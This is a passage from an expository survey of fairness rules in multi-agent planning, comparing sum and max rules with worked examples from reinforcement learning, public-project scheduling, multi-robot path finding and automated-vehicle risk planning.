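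This makes a preference for lotteries coherent, but it is hard on person 2. She has 2 while person 1 has 12, and the planner refuses to help her because she might have won. Someone who wants to protect whoever actually ends up worst off will not think that this lost chance makes up for what she lacks. Defenders of the sum rule can accept the toss in a different way, by treating being passed over without a chance as a further cost to B and including it in her entry, but they then have to say how large that cost is.

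### Measuring fairness before and after

*Efficiency and Fairness in Team Search with Self-Interested Agents* (Rochlin, Aumann and colleagues, 2014) measures both kinds of fairness in a team that sends one member to buy something for everybody. The ex ante score is the lowest expected cost in the team divided by the highest. The ex post score is the same ratio for actual costs, averaged over all possible outcomes. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The coin toss for a cost of 10 scores 1 ex ante and 0 ex post.

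Splitting the bill equally gives the buyer little reason to look for a bargain, though it may seem the obvious way to be fair. Suppose twenty medical students need to share a book that costs $360 new, or $70 second-hand after a search that takes $20 worth of effort. If they split the receipt, the buyer pays $18 towards a new copy, while a second-hand one would cost her $3.50 plus the $20 of effort. She therefore doesn't search, and the group's total cost, including her effort, is $360 instead of $90.

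Rochlin and colleagues prove that a suitable payment fixed in advance is both efficient and completely fair ex ante. If the other students give the buyer $85.50 no matter what she spends, she keeps anything she saves, so she will look for the cheap copy and everybody will bear $4.50. But when the length of the search depends on luck, no reimbursement plan can guarantee equal actual costs, because a receipt doesn't show how much effort the search took.

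In another of their examples, two people need an item that is equally likely to cost 0 or 1,000, and visiting the shop costs 500. Under one efficient reimbursement plan, the buyer bears either 0 or 1,000 and her partner always bears 500. Both have an expected cost of 500, so the plan's ex ante fairness score is 1. Their actual costs are never equal, however, and the ex post score is only 0.25. Rochlin and colleagues think that people often care more about fairness in actual costs than in expected costs, citing the custom of splitting receipts.

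Like a demand for equal shares, these ratios ignore waste. If every student wasted $300, the team would still score 1 on both measures.

Fairness before the outcome is known can differ even more from fairness afterward when somebody has a tiny chance of a huge gain. Igarashi and Oh imagine Tina, who wants only tuna, and Sam, who wants only salmon, dividing three fishing grounds. Two of the grounds hold 5 tons of each fish. The third has a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of tuna and, independently, a 1% chance of holding 1,000 tons of salmon.

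| Division | Expected catch (Tina, Sam) | Probability that neither envies the other afterwards | Expected smaller catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tina gets both known grounds, Sam the third | 10, 10 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| One known ground each, and Sam also gets the third | 5, 15 | 0.99 | 5 |

The division that looks equal in advance gives Sam a 99% chance of catching nothing. The sum rule ranks the two divisions equally, since the expected total is 20 tons under both. Igarashi and Oh also find conditions under which the conflict disappears. For example, suppose each ground's catches of tuna and salmon follow the same Poisson distribution, a standard model of how often something happens in a fixed period. Then any division that leaves nobody envious in expectation also has the best possible chance of leaving nobody envious afterwards.

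*On the fair division of a random object* (2019) gives another reason to accept ex ante fairness, which is that costs assigned by chance tend to even out over repeated decisions. If a new coin toss decides which of two people bears a cost of 10 on each of a hundred days, each person bears 500 on average, and the actual total is between 400 and 600 more than 95% of the time. But taking turns would give each person exactly 500, and the argument doesn't apply to a death or another loss that happens only once.

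### When an agent has to randomise

To take turns, an agent has to remember whose turn it is. Many planning methods produce a policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, so the agent may have to randomise to satisfy the ex ante max rule. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only one state. At every step, the agent chooses between actions that give two parties benefits of (3,0), (0,3) or (1,1). If it must always take the same action, the best choice for the worse-off party is (1,1), which gives each party 1 per step. If it chooses between (3,0) and (0,3) with equal probability, each party gets 1.5 per step on average.

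In a single step, mixing would leave one party with nothing, so a planner who cares about actual benefits would choose (1,1). The case for mixing is stronger over many steps, when the parties' luck can even out.

A planner can find the best mixture with a linear program, which maximises one quantity subject to constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples. She decides how often the agent should take each action, then turns these frequencies into probabilities. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that an endless series of steps is worth ten undiscounted ones. Let x, y and z be the discounted number of times that the agent chooses (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). The planner makes m as large as possible, where

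x + y + z = 10

m ≤ 3x + z

m ≤ 3y + z.

With several states, she needs one balance equation for each state. The discounted number of visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus 0.9 times the flow into it from preceding states.

Averaging the two inequalities gives m ≤ 1.5x + 1.5y + z, and the right-hand side cannot exceed 15. Setting x = y = 5 reaches this limit. The agent then chooses (3,0) and (0,3) half the time each, and each party gets 15.

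The averaged inequality uses a weighted sum of the parties' benefits, with a weight of one half on each. Park and colleagues use the general version of this result. Each set of weights has a largest weighted sum that the agent can achieve, and the smallest of these maximums is the most that the agent can guarantee the worse-off party. This helps with training, because standard methods can teach an agent to maximise a weighted sum even if it has no model of its world.

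But a policy that maximises this weighted sum can be wrong even when its value is correct. With equal weights, (3,0) and (0,3) both score 1.5 per step, so an agent that always chooses (3,0) achieves the correct value of 15, but the parties receive 30 and 0. The second party would be better off if the agent always chose (1,1), which gives each party 10.

Park and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choices are. The bonus makes the agent mix actions that would otherwise tie. In the example, it chooses (3,0) and (0,3) each with probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), where α is the size of the bonus. If α is 0.1, each probability is about 0.498. If α is 1, the agent wastes about 23% of its steps on (1,1). In the tasks they tested, their algorithm raised the lowest return more than earlier methods did.

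### Why earlier costs matter

An agent that looks only at its present surroundings may also overlook costs that people have already borne. Suppose a robot can finish its journey in two ways, which cost two people (2,2) or (0,3). If neither person has borne any earlier cost, (2,2) is better under the max rule, because its largest cost is 2 rather than 3. But if person 1 has already borne a cost of 4 and person 2 none, the totals are (6,2) and (4,3), so (0,3) is better under the max rule. Under the sum rule, (0,3) is better in both cases.

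This reversal breaks ordinary dynamic programming, in which a planner works backwards from the end of a journey. At each junction, she stores the best way to finish and uses it for every route that leads there. Under the max rule, she would store (2,2) and discard (0,3). If the only route to the junction costs (4,0), her complete plan has a largest cost of 6, whereas keeping (0,3) would have given 4.

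Power sums have the same problem, since their ranking also depends on where the planner starts counting. With squared costs and no history, (2,2) has a lower total than (0,3), 8 against 9, but after (4,0), (0,3) has the lower total, 25 against 40.

The planner can repair the method by including each person's accumulated cost in the state. Reaching the junction after costs of (4,0) is then a different state from reaching it with no earlier costs, and she can store a different ending for each. Under the max rule, she takes the largest accumulated cost only when the journey ends.

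Keeping a record of how long each person has waited makes the calculation much larger. If five people can each have waited any whole number of minutes from 0 to 60, there are 61⁵, or about 845 million, possible records for every location. A planner who uses the max rule needs to know only how much longer each person has waited than whoever has waited least, since adding the same delay to everyone doesn't change her choice. That leaves about 67 million records per location. If the journey involves no chance, she can also drop any route that is wasteful compared with another route to the same location, but the number of records can still grow very quickly with the number of people.

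When chance is involved, this repair still works for the ex post max rule. The agent can score each completed journey by the largest total cost to any one person and minimise the average score. This may require memory, but not randomisation. The repair does not work for the ex ante rule, because no score for a single journey can capture each person's expected cost. The linear program handles that rule instead, giving a policy that needs no memory but may randomise.

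### Training agents to remember

In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) train agents with a generalised Gini score, which puts more weight on whoever has less. In one of their examples, one party has already received 10 and the other nothing, and the agent can now give them (0,10) or (5,5). With weights of 0.8 on the lower amount and 0.2 on the higher, (0,10) scores 2 and (5,5) scores 5, so an agent that ignores the past chooses (5,5). But once the earlier 10 is included, the totals are (10,10), which scores 10, and (15,5), which scores 7, so an agent that stores past rewards chooses (0,10).

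Siddique and colleagues built three agents on Envelope, an existing method that uses one neural network to learn policies for many weighted sums. F-MDQ replaces the weighted sum with the Gini score. FN-MDQ also stores each party's accumulated reward, and FNS-MDQ adds randomisation. They compared these agents with Envelope and two other methods in three simulations, averaging the results of five training runs. In one simulation, the agent protects both sea otters and the abalone they eat. In another, it collects gold, gems and stones on a small grid, and in the last it chooses advertisements for seven products.

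Their agents achieved the highest Gini scores in all three simulations. In the otter simulation, FN-MDQ beat F-MDQ, and FNS-MDQ beat both. Siddique and colleagues also measured hypervolume, which is larger when an agent's policies offer better combinations of rewards:

| Agent | Otters and abalone (tens of thousands) | Resources (hundreds of thousands) | Advertisements (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
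| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| F-MDQ | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| FN-MDQ | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| FNS-MDQ | 2.91 ± 0.20 | 24.40 ± 2.22 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

FNS-MDQ has the highest figure in each column, but the differences for advertisements are tiny compared with the variation. Using the Gini score alone did not increase hypervolume in any of the simulations.

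The Gini results are less impressive given that the rival methods were not designed to maximise that score. The rewards also go to species, resources and products, so the experiments don't show how people would fare. Siddique and colleagues prove that policies with memory or randomisation can do at least as well as policies without them, but not that they do better. Their score is computed from expected rewards, and a randomised policy without memory can match the expected rewards of any policy with memory. F-MDQ has neither memory nor randomisation, which may be why adding memory helped.

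They also argue that an agent can find a fairest policy among those that maximise some weighted sum of rewards. In Park and colleagues' example, this is true only if the agent may mix actions. With Gini weights of 0.8 on the lower reward and 0.2 on the higher, always choosing (1,1) scores 1 per step, while always choosing (3,0) or (0,3) scores 0.6. But (1,1) does not maximise any weighted sum, so an agent that can't mix actions would miss it by searching only among policies that do. If the agent can mix actions, choosing (3,0) and (0,3) equally often scores 1.5.

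### Choosing public projects month by month

Repeated decisions can be much harder under the max rule even without chance. Elkind and colleagues show this for a council that chooses one local project each month despite residents' objections. The council can minimise the total number of bad months by picking the project with the fewest objections each month. This is quick and requires no knowledge of later months.

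Minimising the largest number of bad months for any resident is far harder. Deciding whether the council can keep everyone below a given limit is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even if the council chooses between only two projects each month and each project has at most two objectors. If each project has at most one objector, the problem is easy, because the council only has to match each month to a resident who is still below the limit. The problem is also manageable when there are few residents and few limits to meet.

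The council can often get close to the best answer by pretending that it can choose fractions of projects. This gives a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The council then rounds the solution by picking the project with the largest share each month. If there are n residents, some best fractional solution splits at most n of the months, so rounding it adds at most n bad months for anyone. If every project has an objector in every month, the result for five residents over a hundred months is within 25% of the best possible. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a factor smaller than 1.5 of the best.

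The council can also use the fractions as probabilities and draw lots each month, which minimises the largest expected number of bad months. Ex ante fairness is therefore easy to compute here, but finding a fixed calendar that minimises the largest actual number of bad months is hard.

### Fairness at each step and over the whole sequence

If the council applied the max rule to each month separately, it would have no reason to spare someone who had already suffered for a year. Counting only the final totals avoids this but can hide unfairness along the way. In the earlier example, three residents always object to project 2 and two always object to project 1. Choosing project 1 for five months and then project 2 for five months gives everyone five bad months, as alternating does. But if a new council cancels the programme halfway through, the two who object to project 1 will have had five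 bad months and the other three none.

Elkind and colleagues therefore consider checkpoints, which limit how many bad months anyone may have had by a given date. A limit of three bad months in the first five rules out the lopsided calendar. Alternating the bad months between people meets this limit without adding to anyone's final total.

In other cases, limits on individual totals can greatly increase the combined total. Suppose one of a hundred residents objects to project 1 and the other 99 object to project 2. Choosing project 1 for two months causes two bad months in total, both for the same person. If nobody may have more than one bad month, the council has to choose each project once, and the total rises to 100. In the worst case, these limits multiply the smallest possible total by a factor proportional to the number of residents. They can also raise the largest individual total,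 by a factor that grows with the number of limits or the number of residents, whichever is smaller.

A council that learns about projects only as they arise can go wrong even if it keeps the largest running total as low as possible at every step. Suppose it has to give a bad month to Ann or Bob in January and to Cy or Dee in February, and it picks Ann and Cy. If it then has to choose between Ann and Cy in March, one of them will have a second bad month. With foresight, the council could have picked Bob, then Dee, then Ann, so that nobody had more than one. With eight residents and more rounds of this kind, somebody can end up with three bad months when one would have been enough.

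Elkind and colleagues prove that the largest total under this method can exceed the best possible one by a factor proportional to the number of residents. For any method that doesn't know the future, even a randomised one, this factor grows at least as fast as the logarithm of that number. A council that minimises the total number of bad months loses nothing by not knowing the future, because its best choice for each month is the same whatever comes later.

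## Robot fleets and automated driving under each rule

When the council limited each of its hundred residents to one bad month, the total rose from 2 bad months to 100. Planners of robot fleets and automated cars face the same kind of trade-off. Protecting the person who bears the most can greatly increase the burden on everyone else, and minimising the total can leave one person with a very large burden, but there is a limit to how bad either outcome can get.

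### The most that each rule can cost

Suppose a plan imposes costs on n people, and none of the costs is negative. Let T be the smallest total that any available plan achieves, and let M be the smallest achievable value of the largest individual cost. T and M usually come from different plans, but they are linked:

1. No single cost exceeds the total. The sum rule's plan therefore has a largest cost of at most T, and M cannot be higher than that.
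2. A total is never more than n times the largest cost. The max rule's plan therefore has a total of at most nM, and so at most nT.
3. T cannot exceed the total of the max rule's plan, which is at most nM. The largest cost under the sum rule's plan is therefore at most nM too.

With n people, each rule can thus do up to n times worse than the other by the other's standard. If five people face either delays of (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) minutes or 9.9 minutes each, the max rule picks the second plan, whose total is 49.5 minutes instead of 10, or 4.95 times as large. If the second plan instead delays everyone by 2.1 minutes, the sum rule picks the first plan, whose largest delay is 10 minutes instead of 2.1, or about 4.8 times as large. These ratios approach the limit of five as 9.9 rises towards 10 and 2.1 falls towards 2. The ratios for the delivery robot's plans are much smaller. Plan C has 1.2 times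 the smallest total, and plan A has 3.3 times the smallest achievable maximum.

The limits are tighter when every plan costs everyone something, as in a fleet where each robot has its own journey to make. Let M be the smallest achievable maximum cost among n robots, T the smallest achievable total, and L the least that any robot bears under any plan. The sum rule's plan must give some robot at least M and every other robot at least L, so T is at least M + (n − 1)L. The max rule's plan totals at most nM, so if L is half of M, its total is less than twice T, however large the fleet. The sum rule's plan has a weaker guarantee. Its largest cost can reach nM − (n − 1)L, which is (n + 1)/2 times M when L is half of M. With a hundred robots, that is about fifty times M.

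The results differ when the planner is distributing benefits instead of costs. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) used the term "price of fairness" for the share of the total benefit that a planner loses by choosing a fair plan. They showed that if the planner can mix plans in any proportion and everyone's best possible benefit is the same, maximin loses at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² of the total for n people, which is 25% for three people and 44% for five.

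To see why, let S be the largest achievable total. Suppose the planner follows the plan with total S for a share m of the time, and divides the rest among each person's favourite plan so that everyone's benefit reaches m. The plan with total S gives person i a benefit of xᵢ, which is at most 1, so she needs a further m − mxᵢ from her favourite plan. The shares add up to m + nm − mS, and setting this equal to 1 gives m = 1/(n + 1 − S). Maximin guarantees everyone at least m, so its total is at least n/(n + 1 − S). The ratio of this bound to S is smallest when S is (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

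Three people are enough to reach the limit. Suppose one plan gives them benefits of (1, 1, 0) and another gives them (0, 0, 1). Maximin uses each plan half the time, so each person gets an average benefit of 0.5 and the total is 1.5, compared with 2 if the first plan is always used.

When people's best possible benefits differ, maximin can lose almost all of the total benefit. Suppose one plan delays person 1 by ten minutes and four other people not at all, while a second plan delays all five by 9.9 minutes. Compared with a ten-minute delay for everyone, the first plan saves four people ten minutes each, and the second saves all five people 0.1 minutes each. Maximin picks the second plan because person 1 can save at most 0.1 minutes, and this gives up almost 99% of the possible savings. If the planner counts delays instead of time saved, the same choice gives a total about five times the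 minimum.

### Total arrival time and makespan

In fleet planning, the sum rule usually minimises the sum of the robots' arrival times, and the max rule minimises the makespan, the time at which the last robot arrives. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) models the fleet as robots on a network of points joined by links. At each step, a robot waits or moves to a neighbouring point. Two robots may not occupy the same point at once or swap places along a link.

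They show that the two aims can conflict with three robots on a loop. One stretch of the loop is x steps long and the rest is five steps long. The robots can't pass one another, so all of them have to travel in the same direction. Their two possible plans are:

| Direction | Arrival times | Total | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 1, x + 1, x + 1 | 2x + 3 | x + 1 |
| Anticlockwise | x + 4, 4, 4 | x + 12 | x + 4 |

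Going clockwise always makes the last arrival three steps earlier, but it gives a larger total when x is more than 9. If x is 100, a planner that minimises the makespan still goes clockwise, cutting the makespan from 104 to 101 but raising the total from 112 to 203.

Yu and LaValle also consider the total distance and the longest distance any robot travels, and they show that every pair among the four aims can conflict. In one example, four robots must cross a network. If three go left in single file and the fourth takes a slightly longer path on the right, their arrival times add up to 16 and their distances to 13. If all four go left, the total time rises to 18 and the total distance falls to 12, because waiting in a queue adds time but no distance. An operator therefore has to decide whether to count time or energy before choosing between the sum and the maximum.

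The sum was easier to compute for the council, but here all four aims are NP-hard. Yu and LaValle prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a traffic problem. The puzzle is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each variable becomes a robot that travels right along either the upper or the lower of two tracks, and each clause becomes a robot that must travel left along a track that one of its variables has left free. Every robot needs the same minimum number of steps. They can all arrive in that time only if the puzzle has a solution, so a planner who could always find the smallest total or the smallest makespan could also solve the puzzle. Yu and LaValle have nonetheless designed methods that find optimal or nearly optimal plans for hundreds of robots.

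Makespan is also a doubtful measure of fairness, because the last robot to arrive may just have the longest route. Suppose two robots need 30 and 5 steps to reach their destinations but meet at a narrow corridor. If the first robot waits two steps, the arrival times are (32, 5). If the second waits ten steps, they are (30, 15). Minimising the makespan makes the second robot wait ten steps so that the first can arrive two steps earlier. If the planner instead counts each robot's delay beyond its own shortest route, the costs are (2, 0) and (0, 10), and the max rule makes the first robot wait. Minimising the sum also makes the first robot wait, whether the planner counts arrival times or delays.

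The right measure depends on what the robots are doing. If each carries a different customer's order and the customers knew how far away they were, delay beyond the shortest route is closer to what they could complain about. If nobody can start assembling a machine until every part has arrived, the makespan is what matters. But it then measures when a joint task can begin, much like a maximum over time steps, and not fairness between individuals.

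### What fairer routes cost in tests

The worst-case limits are far from what simulated fleets lose. Matsui (2025), in *Investigation of MAPF Problem Considering Fairness and Worst Case*, compared several rules for multi-agent path finding, or MAPF, the task of finding routes on which robots don't collide. In his simulations, entering or waiting on a square cost a whole number of units up to 5 or 10, and a robot's cost was the total along its route. On a small warehouse map with costs of up to 10, the averages over ten random arrangements were as follows, with the total first and the largest individual cost second:

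| Robots | Sum rule | Max rule | Max rule, ties broken by total | Leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 122.0, 45.7 | 123.8, 45.1 | 123.8, 45.1 | 123.8, 45.1 |
| 6 | 198.5, 50.5 | 202.2, 48.8 | 201.7, 48.8 | 203.6, 48.8 |
| 8 | 272.8, 50.8 | 274.6, 49.7 | 273.8, 49.7 | 277.5, 49.7 |

With six robots, the max rule lowered the largest cost by about 3% and raised the total by about 2%. Leximax raised the total by a little under 3% and spread the costs slightly more evenly. On an open map with up to ten robots, the rules nearly always produced the same total and the same maximum. These small differences suggest that fairness adds little to the total cost when each robot's cost comes mostly from its own journey. However, the maps were tiny, and a crowded building with one narrow corridor could be more like Yu and LaValle's loop.

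Leximax took more computation. Matsui used conflict-based search, which first plans each robot's route as if it were alone. When two routes collide, the search splits into two branches, one forbidding the first robot from being at that place and time and the other forbidding the second. It then replans the affected robot's route and continues from the most promising branch. For ten robots on the open map with costs of up to 5, the search examined 3,871 branches under the sum rule and 23,013 under leximax. The max rule with ties broken by the total needed only 787, so protecting the worst-off robot did not itself make the search slow. Leximax's detailed comparisons can keep the search exploring branches that never lead to a good plan.

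Matsui also tried leximax on the individual steps of the routes, for cases where each square's cost falls on a resident or facility nearby. Leximax prefers any number of one-unit steps to a single two-unit step, so the search can send a robot back and forth between two low-cost squares forever to avoid crossing a higher-cost one. Matsui had to limit the length of the routes. Even then, with six robots and costs of up to 10, the total cost rose from 198.5 to 219.6, while the average cost of the worst square crossed fell only from 9.7 to 9.3.

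This version doesn't protect a particular resident either, because each entry is the cost of one crossing, not a resident's total. Leximax would let ten robots pass the same home at a cost of 3 each to avoid a single cost of 4 to someone else.

Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026), in *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, measure welfare instead of cost. A robot's welfare is the value of reaching its destination minus its cost per step times the number of steps. They define three kinds of fairness:

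- A plan is ε-envy-free if no two robots' welfare differs by more than a small amount ε.
- It is max-min fair if it makes the lowest welfare as high as possible.
- It is proportionally fair if no other plan raises the robots' welfare by more, in percentage terms added together, than it lowers it.

Max-min fairness and proportional fairness can require different plans. Suppose the options give two robots welfare of (0.5, 0.5) or (0.4, 0.9). Max-min fairness requires the first. Moving from the first to the second lowers one robot's welfare by 20% and raises the other's by 80%, so proportional fairness requires the second. The algorithms by Anand and colleagues first discard every plan that isn't ε-envy-free, then apply the other two tests to the plans that remain. With a small ε, they discard (0.4, 0.9), and (0.5, 0.5) passes both tests. If ε is above 0.5, they keep both plans, but neither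 passes both tests.

The name "envy-free" also makes the test sound better than it is, since the test requires nearly equal welfare. If two robots work in separate rooms and their shortest routes give them welfare of 0.9 and 0.2, a plan can pass with an ε of 0.1 only if the first robot wastes time. One of the two algorithms, Fair-ICTS, lengthens routes a step at a time and would eventually find such a plan. The other, Fair-CBS, lengthens a route only to avoid a collision, so it would reject the shortest routes and stop, even though Anand and colleagues state that it always finds a fair plan if there is one.

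They tested both algorithms on four standard maps, with 100 random sets of starts and destinations for each setting and a limit of 60 seconds per run. Fair-ICTS took at most about three seconds on average. Fair-CBS took up to about 35 seconds on the smallest map and between 7 and 92 seconds on the largest, although 92 seconds is longer than the time limit should allow. Both algorithms succeeded less often as the number of robots grew. The experiments measure how quickly the algorithms find fair plans, but not how much total welfare is lost by choosing those plans, so the results can't be compared with Matsui's figures.

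### Equal work and equal discomfort

In the problems so far, each robot already has a destination. If the planner also decides which robot does which job, the plan with the lowest total cost may give all the work to one robot. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning* (Pozanco and Borrajo, 2022) describes a warehouse where three robots have to do jobs at eight locations, some of which require a hammer. In the plan that uses the least energy, one robot fetches a hammer and does everything, using 9 units. The fastest plan uses two robots and finishes in six steps, and the third robot does nothing in either plan.

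Pozanco and Borrajo give reasons to share work among robots that don't depend on fairness to the robots. Sharing the work spreads the wear on the machines, and if one robot fails, the others will still complete most of the jobs. Where the workers are people, it may also prevent burnout.

They consider two ways to share the jobs and two ways to share the workload. The first way to share the jobs maximises the smallest number that any robot does, and the second minimises the gap between the largest number and the smallest. Splitting the eight jobs 4, 2 and 2 is as good as any split under the first, because at least one of the three robots has to do two or fewer, but only a split of 3, 3 and 2 is best under the second.

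For workloads, the equivalent versions maximise the smallest workload or minimise the gap between the largest and the smallest. Pozanco and Borrajo note that both can reward pointless work, since a robot that walks in circles raises its own workload. Maximising the smallest workload treats work as a benefit. The max rule would instead minimise the largest workload, so a planner following it would never gain by sending a robot in circles.

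Pozanco and Borrajo's remedy is to make fairness the main aim and use cost to choose among equally fair assignments. But their method estimates the cost of each job separately, from the robot's starting point, before it plans the routes. Three neighbouring jobs that are 10, 11 and 12 steps away count as 33 steps of work, although one trip of 12 steps could complete them all. An assignment that looks equal may therefore be quite unequal. They nevertheless report that fair plans have only slightly higher costs than the lowest-cost plans on several standard problems, which fits Matsui's results.

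A planner can also balance costs when nobody sees the whole system. *The Optimization Trilemma* (Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras, 2026) simulates 1,000 agents that each choose one of several plans, such as times for a household to run its appliances. The agents form a tree and pass summaries up and down it. Each minimises a weighted sum of three quantities: how unevenly the whole system uses its resources, the agents' average discomfort, and the standard deviation of their discomfort, which measures how far individuals typically are from the average. The standard deviation needs only two running totals, one of the discomforts and one of their squares, so accounting for fairness adds almost no communication. In every dataset, the choices settled within 35 rounds.

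The standard deviation, which is neither a sum nor a maximum, ignores waste, as a demand for equal shares does. It is 0 minutes for the delivery robot's plan B and 1.2 minutes for plan C, while the averages are 3 and 2.4 minutes. A planner who minimises a weighted sum of the average and the standard deviation will therefore choose B whenever the standard deviation has more than half the weight of the average.

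In the household data that Nikolić and colleagues used, a household has no discomfort if it keeps its original schedule, and each of its nine alternatives has a discomfort between 0.93 and 0.99. The standard deviation is close to 0.5 if half the households keep their schedules, but almost zero if none do. In the test where unfairness fell sharply for these households, average discomfort had no weight, so the agents had no reason to prefer comfort for everyone to discomfort for everyone.

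The team's bicycle-sharing results are hard to interpret. The team says one test showed no improvement because discomfort was evenly spread from the start, but it also concludes from the same data that optimising for efficiency alone places a disproportionate burden on a few cyclists.

### A driving planner that combines the rules

An automated car more often distributes risks than costs that are sure to occur. Moving left to give a cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic, even if nobody is likely to be hurt either way. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that compares such manoeuvres using the sum, the maximum and a measure of inequality together.

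The planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments and predicts where other road users will go. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends mainly on the sudden change in speed a road user would undergo, and not at all on age or gender. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of about 9.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and about 0.5 for the car. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate harm curve because nothing shields them.

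Each road user's risk is the highest value it reaches along the path. The planner then adds three terms, each with its own weight:

- the average risk to all road users, which the paper calls the Bayes principle and which ranks paths as the sum rule does
- the average difference in risk between every pair of road users
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a chosen power

A fourth term gives less weight to a person's risk if they are responsible for it. If a pedestrian breaks the rules by stepping into the road, the planner might count only part of their risk in the average, but it always counts some. This deliberately violates anonymity, because the cause of a risk now matters as well as its size. Geisslinger and colleagues also assign some responsibility to all motor vehicles, since they create most of the danger on the road.

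Before comparing these scores, the planner sets aside any path whose risk is above a fixed ceiling, unless no other path is available. For instance, it may stay behind a group of cyclists rather than overtake them. A ceiling is a simple way to protect individuals while still minimising a total. If the delivery robot's planner allowed no delay above four minutes and then minimised the total, she would choose plan C. With a ceiling of six minutes she would choose plan D, and with one of ten minutes, plan A. The ceiling therefore affects the choice of plan much as a moral weight would, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave its value to public debate.

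The term for the greatest harm leaves out probability. It measures the worst harm that anyone could suffer, whereas the max rule applied to people's risks would measure the largest risk that anyone faces. Suppose one path exposes a pedestrian to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision with a harm of 1, and another exposes a passenger to a one-in-two chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9. The term favours the second path, although its largest individual risk is 450 times as high. The other two terms favour the first path, so the planner's choice depends on the weights.

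The inequality term can also lead the planner to endanger somebody for no one's benefit if its weight is more than half that of the average. Suppose two road users face risks of 4 and 0 in a thousand. The average is 2 and the difference is 4, so with equal weights the total is 6. If the second person's risk rises to 2, the average is 3 and the difference is 2, so the total falls to 5 and the planner favours the change. With five road users and equal weights, the combined terms multiply the risks, from largest to smallest, by 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so extra risk to the safest person improves the score. The inequality rule that Chen and Hooker describe avoids this because it gives the gaps less weight. Geisslinger and colleagues designed the responsibility term so that the planner would never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the inequality term can still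 make it do so.

They tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the team left out the responsibility term.

Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar or slightly higher. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as shifting risk from vulnerable road users to the car, with vulnerable users gaining more than the car loses. But the harm other road users suffered in simulated accidents was similar under both planners, which the team attributes to the small number of accidents and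 to errors in the risk estimates.

The experiment supports counting other people's risks, which the selfish planner ignores. It can't show whether the sum or the maximum is better, because the ethical planner always used both. A planner that minimised only the average risk might have protected cyclists just as well, since they suffer more in a collision and so contribute more to the average.

### Learning to limit risk

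The three terms can also guide a car that learns by trial and error. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained agents on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The agents earned rewards for progress and smooth driving, with a separate limit on their accumulated risk cost. For "ethical" agents, that cost combined the average risk, the differences in risk and the greatest harm. For "selfish" agents, it included only the risk to the car. High risks were rare, so the training method replayed dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones.

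Li and Okhrin then tested the agents on 75 new scenes. Their main design produced these average risks, alongside an agent that had no risk cost:

| Agent | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
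| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Most of the reduction in other people's risk came from including any risk cost at all. Even the selfish agents endangered others far less than the agent with no risk cost, because avoiding a crash also protects the people the car would have hit. In one scene, the agent with no risk cost tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, while the ethical agent stayed behind the cyclist.

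The ethical agents did better still for other road users at every limit, and at two of the three limits they were also safer for the car itself. Li and Okhrin conclude that considering others can make the car safer too. This is plausible, because both sides usually gain from avoiding a collision. If it is right, conflict between individuals is less common on the road than the loop of three robots suggests. But the differences are small compared with the variation between scenes. At a limit of 0.6, for example, the ethical agent's risk to others was 0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.074. The limit also applied to a different cost for each agent, so the same number may have been stricter for one than for the other.

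The result also depended on the training method. An otherwise similar agent with no memory of recent moments posed more risk to others when trained on the ethical cost than on the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158 at the lowest limit). Li and Okhrin didn't test the average and the greatest harm separately either, so neither driving study shows how a car would behave under the sum rule or the max rule alone.

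### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a purer version of the max rule for crashes that a car can't avoid in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each available action, then chooses the action that self-interested people would accept behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they were passengers or pedestrians. Leben assumes, like Rawls, that they would use maximin, so the car makes the lowest probability of survival as high as possible. It breaks ties as leximin does.

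The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) contrasts this proposal with utilitarian rules and with a "Randian algorithm" that puts the driver first, and considers it both interesting and practical. The proposal is easy to write as a program, provided the car can estimate everyone's chances in a fraction of a second.

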